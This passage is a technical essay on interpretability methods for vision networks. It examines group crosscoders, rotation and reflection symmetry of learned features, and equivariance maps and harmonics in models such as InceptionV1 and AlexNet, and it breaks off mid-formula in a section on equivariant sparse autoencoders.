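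Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum of the lengths partly to make their loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. They recommend the joint length when finding layer-specific or model-specific features isn't important, because it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages features that belong to only one of two models, while the joint length does not produce them.

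Such exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared features, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this type of penalty because the penalty can make shared features look as if they belong to one model. The joint length is therefore a reasonable choice for finding whole feature families.

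Penalizing a feature's joint length barely discourages small blocks. If a feature has one block of length 1, adding a second of length 0.1 raises the sum of the lengths by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005. Training will therefore fill in a small block even if it improves the reconstruction very little. A feature with nonzero values in all 32 blocks is weak evidence of symmetry unless the blocks are also similar in length.

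The joint length also affects how strongly a given λ favours sparsity. A feature that is equally strong in all 32 views can reduce the error in every one of them, while its length grows only 5.7 times. The group crosscoder also used a smaller λ. For the ordinary SAE on mixed3b, Gorton (2024) used 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, almost twelve times as large. Together, these two effects make the sparsity penalty roughly 65 times weaker, relative to the possible gain in accuracy, than in the ordinary SAE. This figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the activations were on the same scale and because the earlier SAE read only one branch of the layer. But it raises the possibility that many features are active at once. The paper on group crosscoders gives neither the typical number of active features nor the size of the dictionary.

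### Finding copies by reordering blocks

With four rotations instead of 32 transformations, we can compare features by hand. Suppose four neurons detect curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Let e1 be the activation vector in which only the first neuron is active, with a value of 1, and define e2, e3 and e4 in the same way.

A feature for the 0-degree curve starts with e1. After a quarter turn, the image contains a 90-degree curve, so the next block is e2. The full dictionary vector is

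A = [e1, e2, e3, e4].

A feature for the 90-degree curve starts one step further on:

B = [e2, e3, e4, e1].

Cosine similarity compares A and B block by block. It multiplies e1 by e2, e2 by e3, and so on, and each product is 0 because the two vectors have no active neuron in common. The plain similarity is therefore 0, even though B describes the same curve from a different starting angle. Moving the blocks of B one place to the left at a time gives:

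| Places moved | Blocks of B | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | e2, e3, e4, e1 | 0 |
| 1 | e3, e4, e1, e2 | 0 |
| 2 | e4, e1, e2, e3 | 0 |
| 3 | e1, e2, e3, e4 | 1 |

Gorton's family similarity is the highest value that any such reordering gives:

S_ij = max over g in the group of cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ).

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are two dictionary vectors, and g·dⱼ is dⱼ with its blocks reordered for the transformation g. The numbers inside each block keep their order. The method doesn't require a list of which neuron corresponds to which under g, because the blocks already contain that information. The vectors are also about 200 times shorter than the activation records that Gorton's earlier matching method would need for 100,000 images.

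For D32, let e be the transformation that changes nothing, r a turn of 22.5 degrees and s a left-right flip. The blocks come in the order

e, r, r², …, r¹⁵, s, sr, sr², …, sr¹⁵,

where sr² means two turns followed by a flip. To rotate a dictionary vector by one step, one moves every block in each half one place to the left and puts the first block of that half at its end.

Reflection is more complicated because a flip reverses the direction of later turns. Flipping an image and then turning it counter-clockwise gives the same result as turning it clockwise and then flipping it. The two halves must therefore change places, and within each half, every block after the first must appear in reverse order:

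s, sr¹⁵, …, sr², sr, e, r¹⁵, …, r², r.

The rule printed in Gorton's paper reverses only the second half of the new vector. It cannot be a reflection, because applying a reflection twice restores the original vector and applying this rule twice does not. If the analysis used the printed rule, it would have underestimated the similarity of some mirrored features. The risk is greatest for S-curves and similar shapes, because simple curves could be matched by rotation alone.

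Two features can have a high family similarity even if the layer follows no simple rule when an image rotates. Suppose a layer responds to a pattern and its three rotated versions with four unrelated activation vectors, v1 to v4. A feature for the original pattern would have the blocks [v1, v2, v3, v4], and one for the pattern after a quarter turn would have [v2, v3, v4, v1]. Their family similarity is 1, even though the four vectors are unrelated. For the same reason, every one-to-one function is equivariant if the output action can be anything.

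If the blocks of two features match after reordering, the features probably detect the same shape at different angles, as the joint tuning curves showed for the curve neurons. The layer must also represent both versions well enough for the crosscoder to give each its own entry. But measuring how regular the change is from one version to the next requires comparing the blocks within a feature.

### Reading a feature's own symmetry

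Comparing each pair of a feature's blocks produces a square table of cosine similarities. With four rotations, a curve has the blocks [e1, e2, e3, e4]. A line looks the same after a half turn, so its blocks are [h, v, h, v], where h and v are the perpendicular activation vectors for a horizontal and a vertical line. A spot looks the same at every angle, so its four blocks are identical. Each row below gives one block's similarities to the blocks for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, in that order.

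| Block | Curve | Line | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The curve gives the identity matrix, with ones only on the diagonal, because each block matches only itself. The line gives a checkerboard and the spot gives a matrix of ones. The number of steps right from the diagonal to the next 1 shows how far a feature must turn before it repeats. The line takes two steps, or 180 degrees, and the spot takes one.

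Neighbouring curve detectors respond to some of the same curves, so with real curves the table's entries off the diagonal are not all zero. If the four neurons respond to a curve with 9, 3, 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of equivariance, the first row becomes 1, 0.40, 0.07 and 0.40. The 16 rotations of D32 are closer together than four quarter turns, so each block should resemble several neighbours and the diagonal should widen into a band.

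With reflections, the table has 32 rows and columns and divides into quarters. The top-left quarter compares rotations with one another, and the bottom-right quarter does the same for the mirrored versions. The other two compare rotations with mirrored versions. Lines of high similarity in these two quarters run in the opposite direction, because a flip reverses the order of the turns. An idealised feature would produce these patterns:

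| Feature | Rotations compared with rotations | Rotations compared with mirrored versions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple curve | Main diagonal only | One line in the opposite direction |
| Straight line | Main diagonal and a match 8 steps away | Two lines in the opposite direction |
| S-curve | Main diagonal and a match 8 steps away | No match |
| Crossed hatching | Matches every 4 steps | Four lines in the opposite direction |
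| Spot | High everywhere | High everywhere |

An S-curve and a straight line both look the same after a 180-degree rotation, so distinguishing them requires the mirrored blocks as well as the rotated ones. The mirrored blocks help because a line matches its mirror image at some angle, while an S-curve never does.

The table also gives some information about the output action. If rotating the image always permutes the neurons, or applies any other orthogonal map, it preserves the angles between activation vectors. The similarity between two blocks then depends only on the number of steps between them, so each row within the top-left quarter should be the previous row shifted by one place. The four unrelated vectors v1 to v4 would generally not produce this pattern, even though they gave a family similarity of 1. If a real feature's rows broke the pattern, that would show that the layer treats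 some orientations differently, as we would expect from the gaps between the curve neurons of mixed3b.

However, cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose a detector for dog heads responds with 10 to an upright head and 1 to an upside-down one, using the same neurons in the same proportions. The two blocks would have a similarity of 1, so the detector would look invariant despite the tenfold difference. Very short blocks cause the opposite problem, because noise can determine their direction. Interpreting the table therefore also requires the lengths of the blocks.

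### The assumptions behind the blocks

The researcher chooses the group before training, and the crosscoder produces one block for every member whether or not the network has that symmetry. A crosscoder that uses D32, which contains only rotations and reflections, cannot show that two features differ only in hue, for example. Gorton suggests using hue rotation or scaling instead. Hue rotation would fit easily because hues form a closed circle, but sizes do not, so a change of scale would shift the blocks at one end of the range to sizes that have no block.

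As with Gorton's earlier matching method, the 22.5-degree steps may not fit the spacing of the features. The mismatch can reach 11.25 degrees, which keeps the family similarity below 1 even for perfect copies.

Matching positions across the grid relies on convolution. The crosscoder rotates the whole image around its centre, which for a patch away from the centre is equivalent to rotating the patch about its own midpoint and then moving it. Because convolution is equivariant to shifts, undoing the move in the activation grid leaves essentially only the effect of the rotation. In a vision transformer whose early features depend on particular rows or patches, the effects of the new position would be mixed up with those of the new angle.

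Transforming images and activations on a square grid introduces another error. Only 8 of the 32 transformations, the quarter turns and their mirrored versions, map the grid exactly onto itself. The other 24 require interpolation or rounding, both in the image and when the activation grid is turned back. Turning back the activation grid is less precise, because neighbouring positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. Interpolation also blurs fine texture, which may weaken detectors that depend on it. A feature might then seem to change at every fourth rotation only because those rotations leave the image sharp. Checking whether the lengths of the feature's blocks follow the same pattern would help detect this artefact.

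Because the encoder receives only one view, the blocks can contain only what is predictable from that view. Suppose two objects produce the same activations in mixed3b when upright, but when they are upside down, one neuron's activation is 10 for the first object and 0 for the second. If the objects are equally common, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 5, which neither object produces. A block is therefore an average over everything that produces the same activations in the original image, and it may hide differences that appear only after the image is rotated.

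Ordinary photographs also determine which features the crosscoder learns. During training it sees many upside-down dogs, but almost always as views to reconstruct rather than as input to the encoder. It can learn how the network responds to an upside-down dog and store that in the blocks of a feature for upright dogs. But it has little reason to learn a separate feature that becomes active when the dog is upside down in the original photograph. If the network has such a feature, the family will seem to lack a member. One remedy would be to start each example from a randomly chosen member of the orbit, so that the encoder sees every orientation equally often.

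## What the group crosscoder found, and how it compares with a sparse autoencoder

For mixed3b, Gorton's paper on the group crosscoder presents a map that sorts the learned features into families, along with tables showing how individual features change as the image rotates.

### A map of the families

To draw the map, Gorton computed the family similarity of every pair of features, which is the highest cosine similarity that any rotation or reflection of the blocks can produce. She then used UMAP, a method that arranges points in fewer dimensions so that nearest neighbours stay close together, first to place the features in four dimensions and then to reduce these to two.

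The features form clusters that largely match the families researchers had already described by hand. In the cluster of "divots and corners" (a divot is a sharp, protruding curve), the features change gradually from angular to curved.

Family similarity makes this kind of gradient easier to see. Two corner features that differ only in orientation have a similarity near 1, so they should appear close together. The remaining distances can then reflect other properties, such as how sharply the corner bends.

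The gradient also means that corners and divots may not be separate features. Michaud and colleagues showed that an SAE may divide one continuous property among many entries. Their simulations suggest that an SAE with 100 million entries might discover only 3 million different features if a single very common feature varies continuously and finer divisions of it keep lowering the loss. Most entries would go to that common feature. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, but a large cluster on Gorton's map doesn't necessarily mean that the network has many distinct features of that kind.

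The boundaries between families are much clearer than on Gorton's map of a standard SAE's dictionary vectors, and Gorton concludes that group crosscoders separate families more precisely than standard SAEs do.

### Two changes at once

The two maps differ in both the model and the similarity measure. Gorton used the best match over the group for the crosscoder and plain cosine similarity for the SAE, so the comparison covers only two of the four combinations of model and measure.

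| | Plain cosine similarity | Best match over the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Blurred boundaries | Not reported |
| Group crosscoder | Not reported | Distinct clusters |

The measure alone could produce such a difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a curve produces activations of 9, 3, 0 and 1 in four curve neurons, and each quarter turn shifts these values by one place. A straight line with the same tangent excites the neurons for opposite curves equally, giving 9, 3, 9 and 3. A perfect SAE would have these lists as its dictionary vectors, and a perfect crosscoder would have them as its blocks.

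| Features compared | Plain cosine, SAE | Best match, crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Curves at 0° and 90° | 0.40 | 1 |
| Curves at 0° and 180° | 0.07 | 1 |
| Curve at 0° and line with the same tangent | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Both models have learned exactly the same features, but the similarity measure affects how a map groups them. Under plain cosine similarity, the curve is closer to the line than to any of the other curves, so a map would tend to group features by orientation and mix the families. Under the best match over the group's transformations, the four curves coincide and the line stays separate.

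Real curve features are more closely spaced than these. UMAP can join a chain of neighbours, each turned slightly further than the last. This may explain why Gorton's SAE map still showed structure among the curve detectors.

The two models also differ in ways that have little to do with symmetry. Gorton's SAE recipe uses a much stronger sparsity penalty than the crosscoder's and makes about 500 passes through the data instead of one. The size of the crosscoder's dictionary is unknown, but if it was smaller than the SAE's, the crosscoder's map would be less crowded and the gaps easier to see.

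*IRIS* (2026), a study of orientation selectivity in vision transformers, shows how to control for such differences. It uses a separate SAE for every model and layer, each with 2,048 features, the same sparsity penalty, 2,000 training steps and the same 256 photographs. These settings therefore can't explain differences in the share of orientation-selective features.

UMAP also adds uncertainty, because it preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. The width of a gap therefore means little, and UMAP can break a continuous spread of points into clumps. Gorton ran it twice, so the second round could widen gaps that the first had created. This doesn't explain why the two maps differ, since both went through two rounds, but it could make a modest difference in similarity look sharp. Gorton compares the maps only by eye and gives no score for how well the clusters separate or how closely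 they match the hand-made families.

The comparison is defensible if the goal is to sort a layer's features. The better measure depends on having blocks to reorder, and an ordinary SAE has none. The crosscoder's training supplies them, so it is reasonable to judge the training and the measure together as one method. The match with the hand-made families also counts in the method's favour. Olah and colleagues had sorted the neurons using feature visualisations, photographs and weights, and UMAP had no access to their labels. An artefact of UMAP could exaggerate the gap between two families but would be unlikely to reproduce the families themselves.

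However, this defence doesn't show that training on transformed images produces better features. One could also give an ordinary SAE blocks after training. Keep its feature strengths f fixed and, for each transformation g, find the matrix D_g and the constant vector b_g that minimise the average of

‖a(gI) − b_g − D_g f‖²,

where a(gI) is the activation vector for the transformed image. This is ordinary linear regression. Each column of D_g is one feature's block for that transformation, so the family similarity can be computed just as for the crosscoder. If the resulting map had equally clear boundaries, the crosscoder's advantage would be convenience rather than better features.

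The match with earlier work is also less independent than it seems, because Gorton knew the hand-made families before interpreting the clusters. The paper also doesn't report how many features fit no family.

### Curves and lines

Gorton also compared the 32 blocks within each of three features, which ranged from strongly curved to straight. As expected from the shapes' geometry, the curve features match themselves only after a full turn, while the line feature, number 295, also matches itself after 180 degrees. Its table therefore has two extra lines of high similarity, one on each side of the main diagonal. Gorton found these patterns without drawing artificial curves or measuring tuning curves.

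The patterns are better evidence of what the features detect than of whether the network is equivariant. A straight line rotated by 180 degrees is the same image, and any network, even one with random weights, gives the same activations for the same image. The match at 180 degrees is therefore mainly evidence that the feature detects lines. However, many edges in photographs are dark on one side and light on the other, and rotating them by 180 degrees swaps the sides, so the match isn't entirely automatic. Either the layer's activations depend little on which side is dark, or feature 295 responds to both kinds of edge and the difference averages out in its blocks.

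The more equivariant the features are, the more closely each row of the tables should match the previous row shifted by one step. Gorton presents the tables as images and doesn't measure how far they depart from this pattern. The paper also doesn't report the lengths of the blocks or how accurately the crosscoder reconstructs each of the 32 views. If the reconstructions were much worse at 22.5 degrees than at 90, for example, the blocks for the intermediate angles would be less trustworthy.

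Three features are too few to tell how common each kind of symmetry is. But the calculation is automatic, so running it on the whole dictionary would count the features that repeat after 90, 180 or 360 degrees, and those that match their own mirror images. Olah and colleagues had no such count for the neurons. The calculation could also check for known differences between layers. Curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, so the tables for curve features in those layers should show a faint match at 180 degrees that disappears in mixed3b.

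### Experiments that would settle the comparison

The easiest test is to redraw the crosscoder's map with plain cosine similarity, which requires no new training and would show whether the boundaries depend on reordering the blocks. The other missing combination is an ordinary SAE with blocks fitted to it. For a fair comparison, both models should have the same number of features, train on the same positions, and have a similar number of features active at once.

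The measure also needs a baseline, because choosing the best of 32 alignments can only raise a similarity, even between unrelated features. One baseline could replace the group's reorderings with 32 random ones, using the same set for every pair of features. Features that respond equally at all angles would still match, but rotated copies should not. If the clusters of curves and corners stayed just as clear, rotation and reflection would explain little of the clustering. Using a wrong group instead of random reorderings could be too weak a test. For example, if the blocks were treated as a single cycle of 32 turns, moving them by one place would still put 30 of them where a real rotation puts them.

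Comparing this map with one from an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would show how much of it comes from training. Some clusters might appear even in the untrained copy, because family similarity can be high in a layer with no rotated detectors. If the two maps were similar, the clusters would mostly reflect the shapes in the photographs, and the regularity of the block tables would distinguish the networks better than the maps.

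One could also measure agreement with the hand-made families, because their labels for the neurons of mixed3b are available as a data file. This would involve giving each feature the label of the neuron that dominates its first block, grouping the features by family similarity without using UMAP, and comparing the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Many features won't correspond to a single neuron, so a person who hasn't seen the map should also sort a sample of the features by eye. Doing the same for the SAE would quantify the claimed "more precise separation".

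Research on language models suggests further checks. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo used crosscoders to look for features specific to either a language model or a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics. As a control, they trained 12 crosscoders on pairs of identical activations, and none produced such features. When they compared the two models, the model-specific features reappeared across training runs with different random seeds. But removing those features had no detectably greater effect on the task than a random change of the same size.

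For a group crosscoder, the equivalent of the identical pair would be 32 copies of the same upright image, which should give every feature 32 matching blocks. Retraining would show whether the same clusters return. To test whether the network uses a family, one could remove it from the activations and compare the damage with that from a random change.

### Later work

Gorton posted the preprint on 31 October 2024 and last revised it a day later. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the map. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses a group crosscoder to look for feature families in another layer or network, or under a group that includes hue or scale, either. Later studies of other layers and networks, such as Bozoukov's and *IRIS*, use types of SAE instead. Michaud and colleagues, including Gorton, cite group crosscoders but don't apply them.

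Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check that they were using the same network. While preparing the earlier SAE study, Gorton found that a PyTorch version of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in its normalisation layers, and that this changed the network's behaviour significantly.

In the main follow-up, Erdogan and Lucic wrote their own implementation of the group crosscoder as a baseline for their equivariant SAEs. An equivariant SAE gives a feature the same strength for every orientation of an input, and separately learns one or two matrices that describe how all the activations change. A group crosscoder stores a block for every combination of feature and transformation, so its dictionary grows with the size of the group. For D32, 480 channels and 3,840 features, its decoder needs about 59 million weights, while the dictionary and two matrices of an equivariant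 SAE would need about 2.3 million. The equivariant SAE is smaller because it assumes that the same linear maps apply to every feature, whereas a group crosscoder lets each feature change in its own way.

Erdogan and Lucic used the group crosscoder as one of the baselines in their test on artificial activations. They repeated the test with orbits of 8, 16 and 32 versions and got similar results. The written results don't give the group crosscoder's scores separately, and the experiment didn't test whether the features fall into families.

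Their experiments on trained networks compare equivariant and ordinary SAEs more directly. In one, a classifier had to identify the shapes in an image from activations that each SAE had reconstructed using only a few selected features. The table shows F1 scores, which penalise both missed shapes and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. Scores are averaged over three networks, for quarter turns and flips, with eight active features per input and up to 16 selected for the reconstruction.

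| Question about the image | Best ordinary SAE | Best equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain this shape? | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Is the shape in this orientation? | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Is the shape in this position? | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The large gain for orientation may be misleading. To reconstruct the activations of a rotated image, an equivariant SAE has to apply the matrix for that rotation, so it must already know the rotation. If the classifier received activations reconstructed in this way, they contained a strong clue to the orientation, which the ordinary SAE had to recover from the activations. Knowing the rotation gives no such advantage in detecting whether a shape is present, and the two methods score almost the same on that task. The equivariant SAEs led by more there when the reconstruction used fewer selected features, scoring 0.62 against 0.50 with two. Erdogan and Lucic's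 tables of these scores don't include the group crosscoder.

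## How activations move when the input is transformed

The blocks of a group crosscoder describe how each feature changes when the image rotates. Lenc and Vedaldi instead looked for a single rule that predicts the whole activation vector of the transformed image from that of the original. They studied the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of edge directions, and the convolutional network AlexNet.

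### Fitting a map

For a transformation g, they looked for a matrix A and a constant vector b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for every image x, and chose the A and b that gave the smallest average error on a sample of images. The difficulty is the number of weights. Even for a 5 × 5 array of cells in the hand-designed description, A had about a million entries, and there were only 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly. It failed to recover even the half turn, for which the true map is an exact permutation.

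The fit worked when each row of A was limited to five non-zero entries, so that each new value depended on at most five old ones. This version predicted the new values without error for the half turn and stayed accurate at other angles. Lenc and Vedaldi also trained a classifier to tell cats' heads from dogs' heads. It worked almost as well on rotated images as on the originals when a fitted map first corrected for the rotation.

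In AlexNet, the map from an image's activations to those of its transformed version has two steps. The first moves each activation vector to the position where the transformation puts that part of the image. The second mixes the channels by applying the same small linear filters at every position, which greatly reduces the number of weights.

To test a map, Lenc and Vedaldi transformed an image, ran it through the early layers of AlexNet, used the map to undo the transformation in the activations, and passed the result to the later layers. The table shows how often the network's top prediction was then wrong. The error rate for untransformed images is 43%.

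| Layer where the map acts | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Conv2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Conv3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Conv4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| Conv5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

A left-right flip needs no correction, because AlexNet's output is already nearly invariant to it. The network does poorly on upside-down and sideways images, but a linear map in the first layer restores almost all of the lost accuracy. The correction is less complete in deeper layers. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that these layers are too specialised to be corrected perfectly for transformations absent from the training data. This is consistent with the scarcity of rotated copies of features in the later layers of InceptionV1.

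The maps in the table were trained on image labels, so they may partly adapt the network to rotated images instead of undoing the rotation. Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted maps only to reproduce the activations as closely as possible. From Conv3 onwards, these maps had smaller reconstruction errors than the label-trained maps but led to more misclassified images. A small distance between activation vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that the later layers will produce similar outputs from them.

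### Why a good fit does not identify the features

Suppose a flip swaps two features, a left-pointing snout with strength a and a right-pointing snout with strength b. If each feature has its own neuron, the fitted map swaps the two neurons. But the network could instead store a + b in one neuron and a − b in another. The flip then leaves the first neuron unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. Both maps fit perfectly, although in the second case neither neuron detects a snout pointing in a particular direction.

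If a matrix B converts one set of coordinates into another, the map A becomes BAB⁻¹ and fits equally well. A map can also fit well whether the network learns invariant features or groups of features that change together, the two routes to equivariance that *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes.

Lenc and Vedaldi tried to identify the invariant channels. They ranked channels by how well each one predicted its own value after the transformation, then replaced the top-ranked rows of the map with rows that left those channels unchanged. They kept replacing rows as long as classification got no more than 5% worse in relative terms. For left-right flips, 54% of the channels in Conv1 counted as invariant, rising to 255 out of 256 in Conv5. For quarter turns, 44% did in Conv1 and between 11% and 31% in the later layers.

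The figure for Conv5 doesn't rule out mirrored pairs of detectors like those in the middle layers of InceptionV1. If later layers respond equally to left-facing and right-facing heads, leaving the detectors for the two unswapped does no harm, so both detectors count as invariant.

A map's eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies certain directions, stay the same under a change of coordinates. Both maps in the snout example have eigenvalues 1 and −1. The flip preserves the sum of the two features (eigenvalue 1) and changes the sign of their difference (eigenvalue −1). For rotations, the same analysis leads to harmonics.

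### Ten detectors in a ring

Imagine ten curve detectors spaced exactly 36 degrees apart, with responses a₀ to a₉. (The real ones in mixed3b are unevenly spaced.) Turning the image by 36 degrees passes each response to the next detector. For each whole number k from 0 to 5, define a pair of numbers

pₖ = Σ aⱼ cos(36° × jk) and qₖ = Σ aⱼ sin(36° × jk),

where the sums run over the ten detectors. This pair is the k-th harmonic, or Fourier component, of the responses. When the image turns by one step, aⱼ takes the place of aⱼ₊₁, which adds 36k degrees to every angle in the formulas. The pair (pₖ, qₖ) therefore rotates by 36k degrees in its own plane and doesn't mix with the other pairs.

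For k = 0, the pair reduces to the sum of all the responses, which never changes. For k = 5, it reduces to a sum with alternating signs, which changes sign at every step. The other four harmonics have two numbers each, so there are ten numbers and no information is lost. Reordering the ten neurons is the same as rotating four planes at different speeds, changing the sign of one number and leaving another unchanged.

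How much each harmonic matters depends on the shape of the response. The table uses three invented sets of responses:

- a broad bump: 10, 7, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 7
- a single active detector: 10 and nine zeros
- a pattern that repeats after 180 degrees, as when a straight line excites opposite detectors equally: 10, 7, 2, 2, 7, 10, 7, 2, 2, 7

The figures are shares of the energy, meaning the squared length of the response vector, after subtracting the average response.

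| Harmonic | Rotation per 36° step | Broad bump | Single detector | Repeats after 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36° | 80% | 22% | 0% |
| 2 | 72° | 19% | 22% | 100% |
| 3 | 108° | 1% | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 144° | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 5 | 180° | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The broad bump varies gradually around the ring, so the first two harmonics describe almost all of it. When only one detector is active, the activation changes abruptly at that detector, so describing it requires every harmonic.

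The last column follows from the symmetry. The pattern must repeat after five steps, or 180 degrees, but this rotation takes each odd harmonic through an odd number of half turns, which changes its sign. Each odd harmonic must therefore equal its own negative, so it must be zero.

Harmonics also show how ten detectors can represent every orientation. Rotating the k-th pair by 18k degrees predicts the responses after a turn of 18 degrees, which lies halfway between two detectors. This works well when the high harmonics are weak, as they are for a broad bump. The earlier layer that stores an angle as cos θ and sin θ is the simplest case because it has only the first harmonic.

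### Feature manifolds

As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the ten responses trace a closed loop in a ten-dimensional space. For the broad bump, this loop is fairly close to a flat circle. The loop is an example of a feature manifold, a curved set of activation vectors produced by varying a continuous property such as orientation.

One can describe the loop as ten features or as one multidimensional feature, and the activations are the same either way. Treating it as one feature avoids an arbitrary count, because an SAE can divide the same circle among different numbers of entries. Studying circuits still requires the ten-feature description, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the weights in the curve circuit connect particular detectors.

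*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* describes an attempt to find continuous properties automatically, without labels or transformed images. The researchers collected one activation vector from each of a million ImageNet photographs and looked for the main directions of variation. They generated images for a series of points along each direction and judged by eye what changed.

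The first test used 28 artificial striped edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). Independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, missed the angle, and two other methods found nothing. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis with 16 components recovered every property the researchers expected: frequency, angle, phase and four kinds of colour contrast.

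The expectations came from the hand-made catalogue of neurons, so the method reproduced known results but didn't discover new ones. The researchers also had no numerical test of success, and they warn that people tend to notice the changes they are looking for. The ring of detectors suggests that the method is also limited by inspecting one direction at a time. A straight path through activation space never returns to its starting point, so representing a full circle of orientations takes at least two directions.

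### Hue in pretrained networks

The most detailed harmonic measurements concern colour. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) asks whether one can edit a network's activations to match those it would produce if an object's hue changed. Sun rendered simple shapes in hues all around the colour wheel and recorded the activations of four pretrained image networks and an object detector. Subtracting the average activation and splitting the rest into harmonics of the hue angle gives the same kind of table as for the ring.

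For every shape, the first two harmonics contained 84% to 88% of the energy. These harmonics also rotated in nearly the same planes for different shapes. Sun found that the cosine of the angle between planes was at least 0.96, or an angle of at most about 16 degrees. For the seventh harmonic and above, the cosine fell to between 0.54 and 0.92. So when a square and a hexagon change hue, their activations move in almost the same planes, though by different amounts.

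Most of this seemingly emergent symmetry doesn't come from training. An untrained network scored 0.976 on Sun's measure of how well the activations preserve the circular structure, and a trained one scored 0.868. The pixel values explain part of this. As hue goes round the colour wheel at constant saturation and brightness, a pixel's red value stays high for a third of the circle, falls steadily, stays low for a third and rises again. About 95% of the energy of this wave is in its first harmonic, so any network that distorts its input only mildly will show strong low harmonics. Sun concludes that training reorganises the circular structure but doesn't create it.

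Simple harmonics don't guarantee that the output transforms linearly either. Suppose a layer stores a hue h as the three numbers cos h, sin h and cos 2h. These determine the hue completely, but for most changes of hue no linear map can turn the old numbers into the new ones, because the new cos 2h is a mixture of the old cos 2h and sin 2h, and the layer doesn't store sin 2h. When Sun added sin 2h, the linear map became exact. A layer that stored only the second harmonic, cos 2h and sin 2h, would also have a linear map, but it couldn't distinguish opposite hues.

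In the pretrained networks, a map built from three or four harmonics predicted the activations for other hues from those for a fixed starting hue, with a squared error of 0.17% to 0.40%. This was 7 to 17 times better than leaving the activations unchanged, even for shapes that Sun had not used to fit the map. But when the starting activations were also new, the best single map did worse than making no change. Using a separate map for each 40-degree segment of the colour wheel was 1.6 to 16 times better than making no change. The activations therefore move regularly over short stretches of the colour wheel, but no single linear map that Sun tried works for the whole wheel.

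Sun also tested linear maps on photographs, scoring each map by its effect on the network's output. A score of 1 means editing the activations had the same effect as recolouring the image, and 0 means it was no better than leaving them unchanged.

| Network | First depth | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
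| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.21 | – |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.10 | – |

The first two networks are convolutional and the other two are vision transformers. The dashes mark places where an edit can no longer affect the transformer's output. The scores fall with depth in all four networks, as they did for quarter turns in AlexNet.

Part of the problem is that an image's output doesn't fully determine what its output will be after a change of hue. Under Shakerinava and colleagues' condition for equivariance, images with the same output must still have matching outputs after the same change of hue. Sun took pairs of images whose outputs were among the closest 1%. After the hue changed, only 25% to 46% of these pairs were still that close. This is far more than the 1% expected by chance, but even a very complicated map from the old outputs to the new ones could only be approximately right.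 The structure also breaks down for greyish colours, because grey has no hue.

Sun's results confirm that geometric scores can be misleading. A random orthogonal map scored best on one measure of movement in the right direction at 15 of the 42 places tested, but at all 42 its effect on the output was worse than leaving the activations unchanged.

The low harmonics can be used to estimate hue. Sun trained a small network to convert activations into six numbers that rotate by a rule fixed in advance when the hue changes. The network estimated the hue of unseen shapes with a median error of 3.4 degrees, and that of regions in photographs with one dominant hue to within 8 degrees. Sun could not run the same test for rotation because rotating the input hardly changed the classifiers' outputs, so the paper has little bearing on families of rotated detectors.

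### One matrix for every quarter turn

The equivariant SAE combines a fitted map with a dictionary of features. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, a workshop paper by Erdogan and Lucic (2025), introduced the original version. They studied small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Each artificial image contained four shapes, one per quadrant, chosen from a set of eight. The group of transformations consisted of rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

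Erdogan and Lucic fitted a single matrix M to the 256 activations of the middle layer. If g is a quarter turn, M should predict the effect of one turn, M² that of two turns and M³ that of three. Training minimised the average of

‖f(gᵖx) − Mᵖf(x)‖²

over images x and numbers of turns p. The matrix explained 98.7% of the variance in the activations of rotated images. Assuming that rotation changes nothing explained 5% for a convolutional autoencoder and 49% for a fully connected one. The matrix therefore captured real movement, particularly in the convolutional network.

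The second part is an SAE that ignores rotation. Whichever version of an image it receives, it has to reconstruct the activations of the unrotated version, so it minimises the average of

‖f(x) − D(E(f(gᵖx)))‖²,

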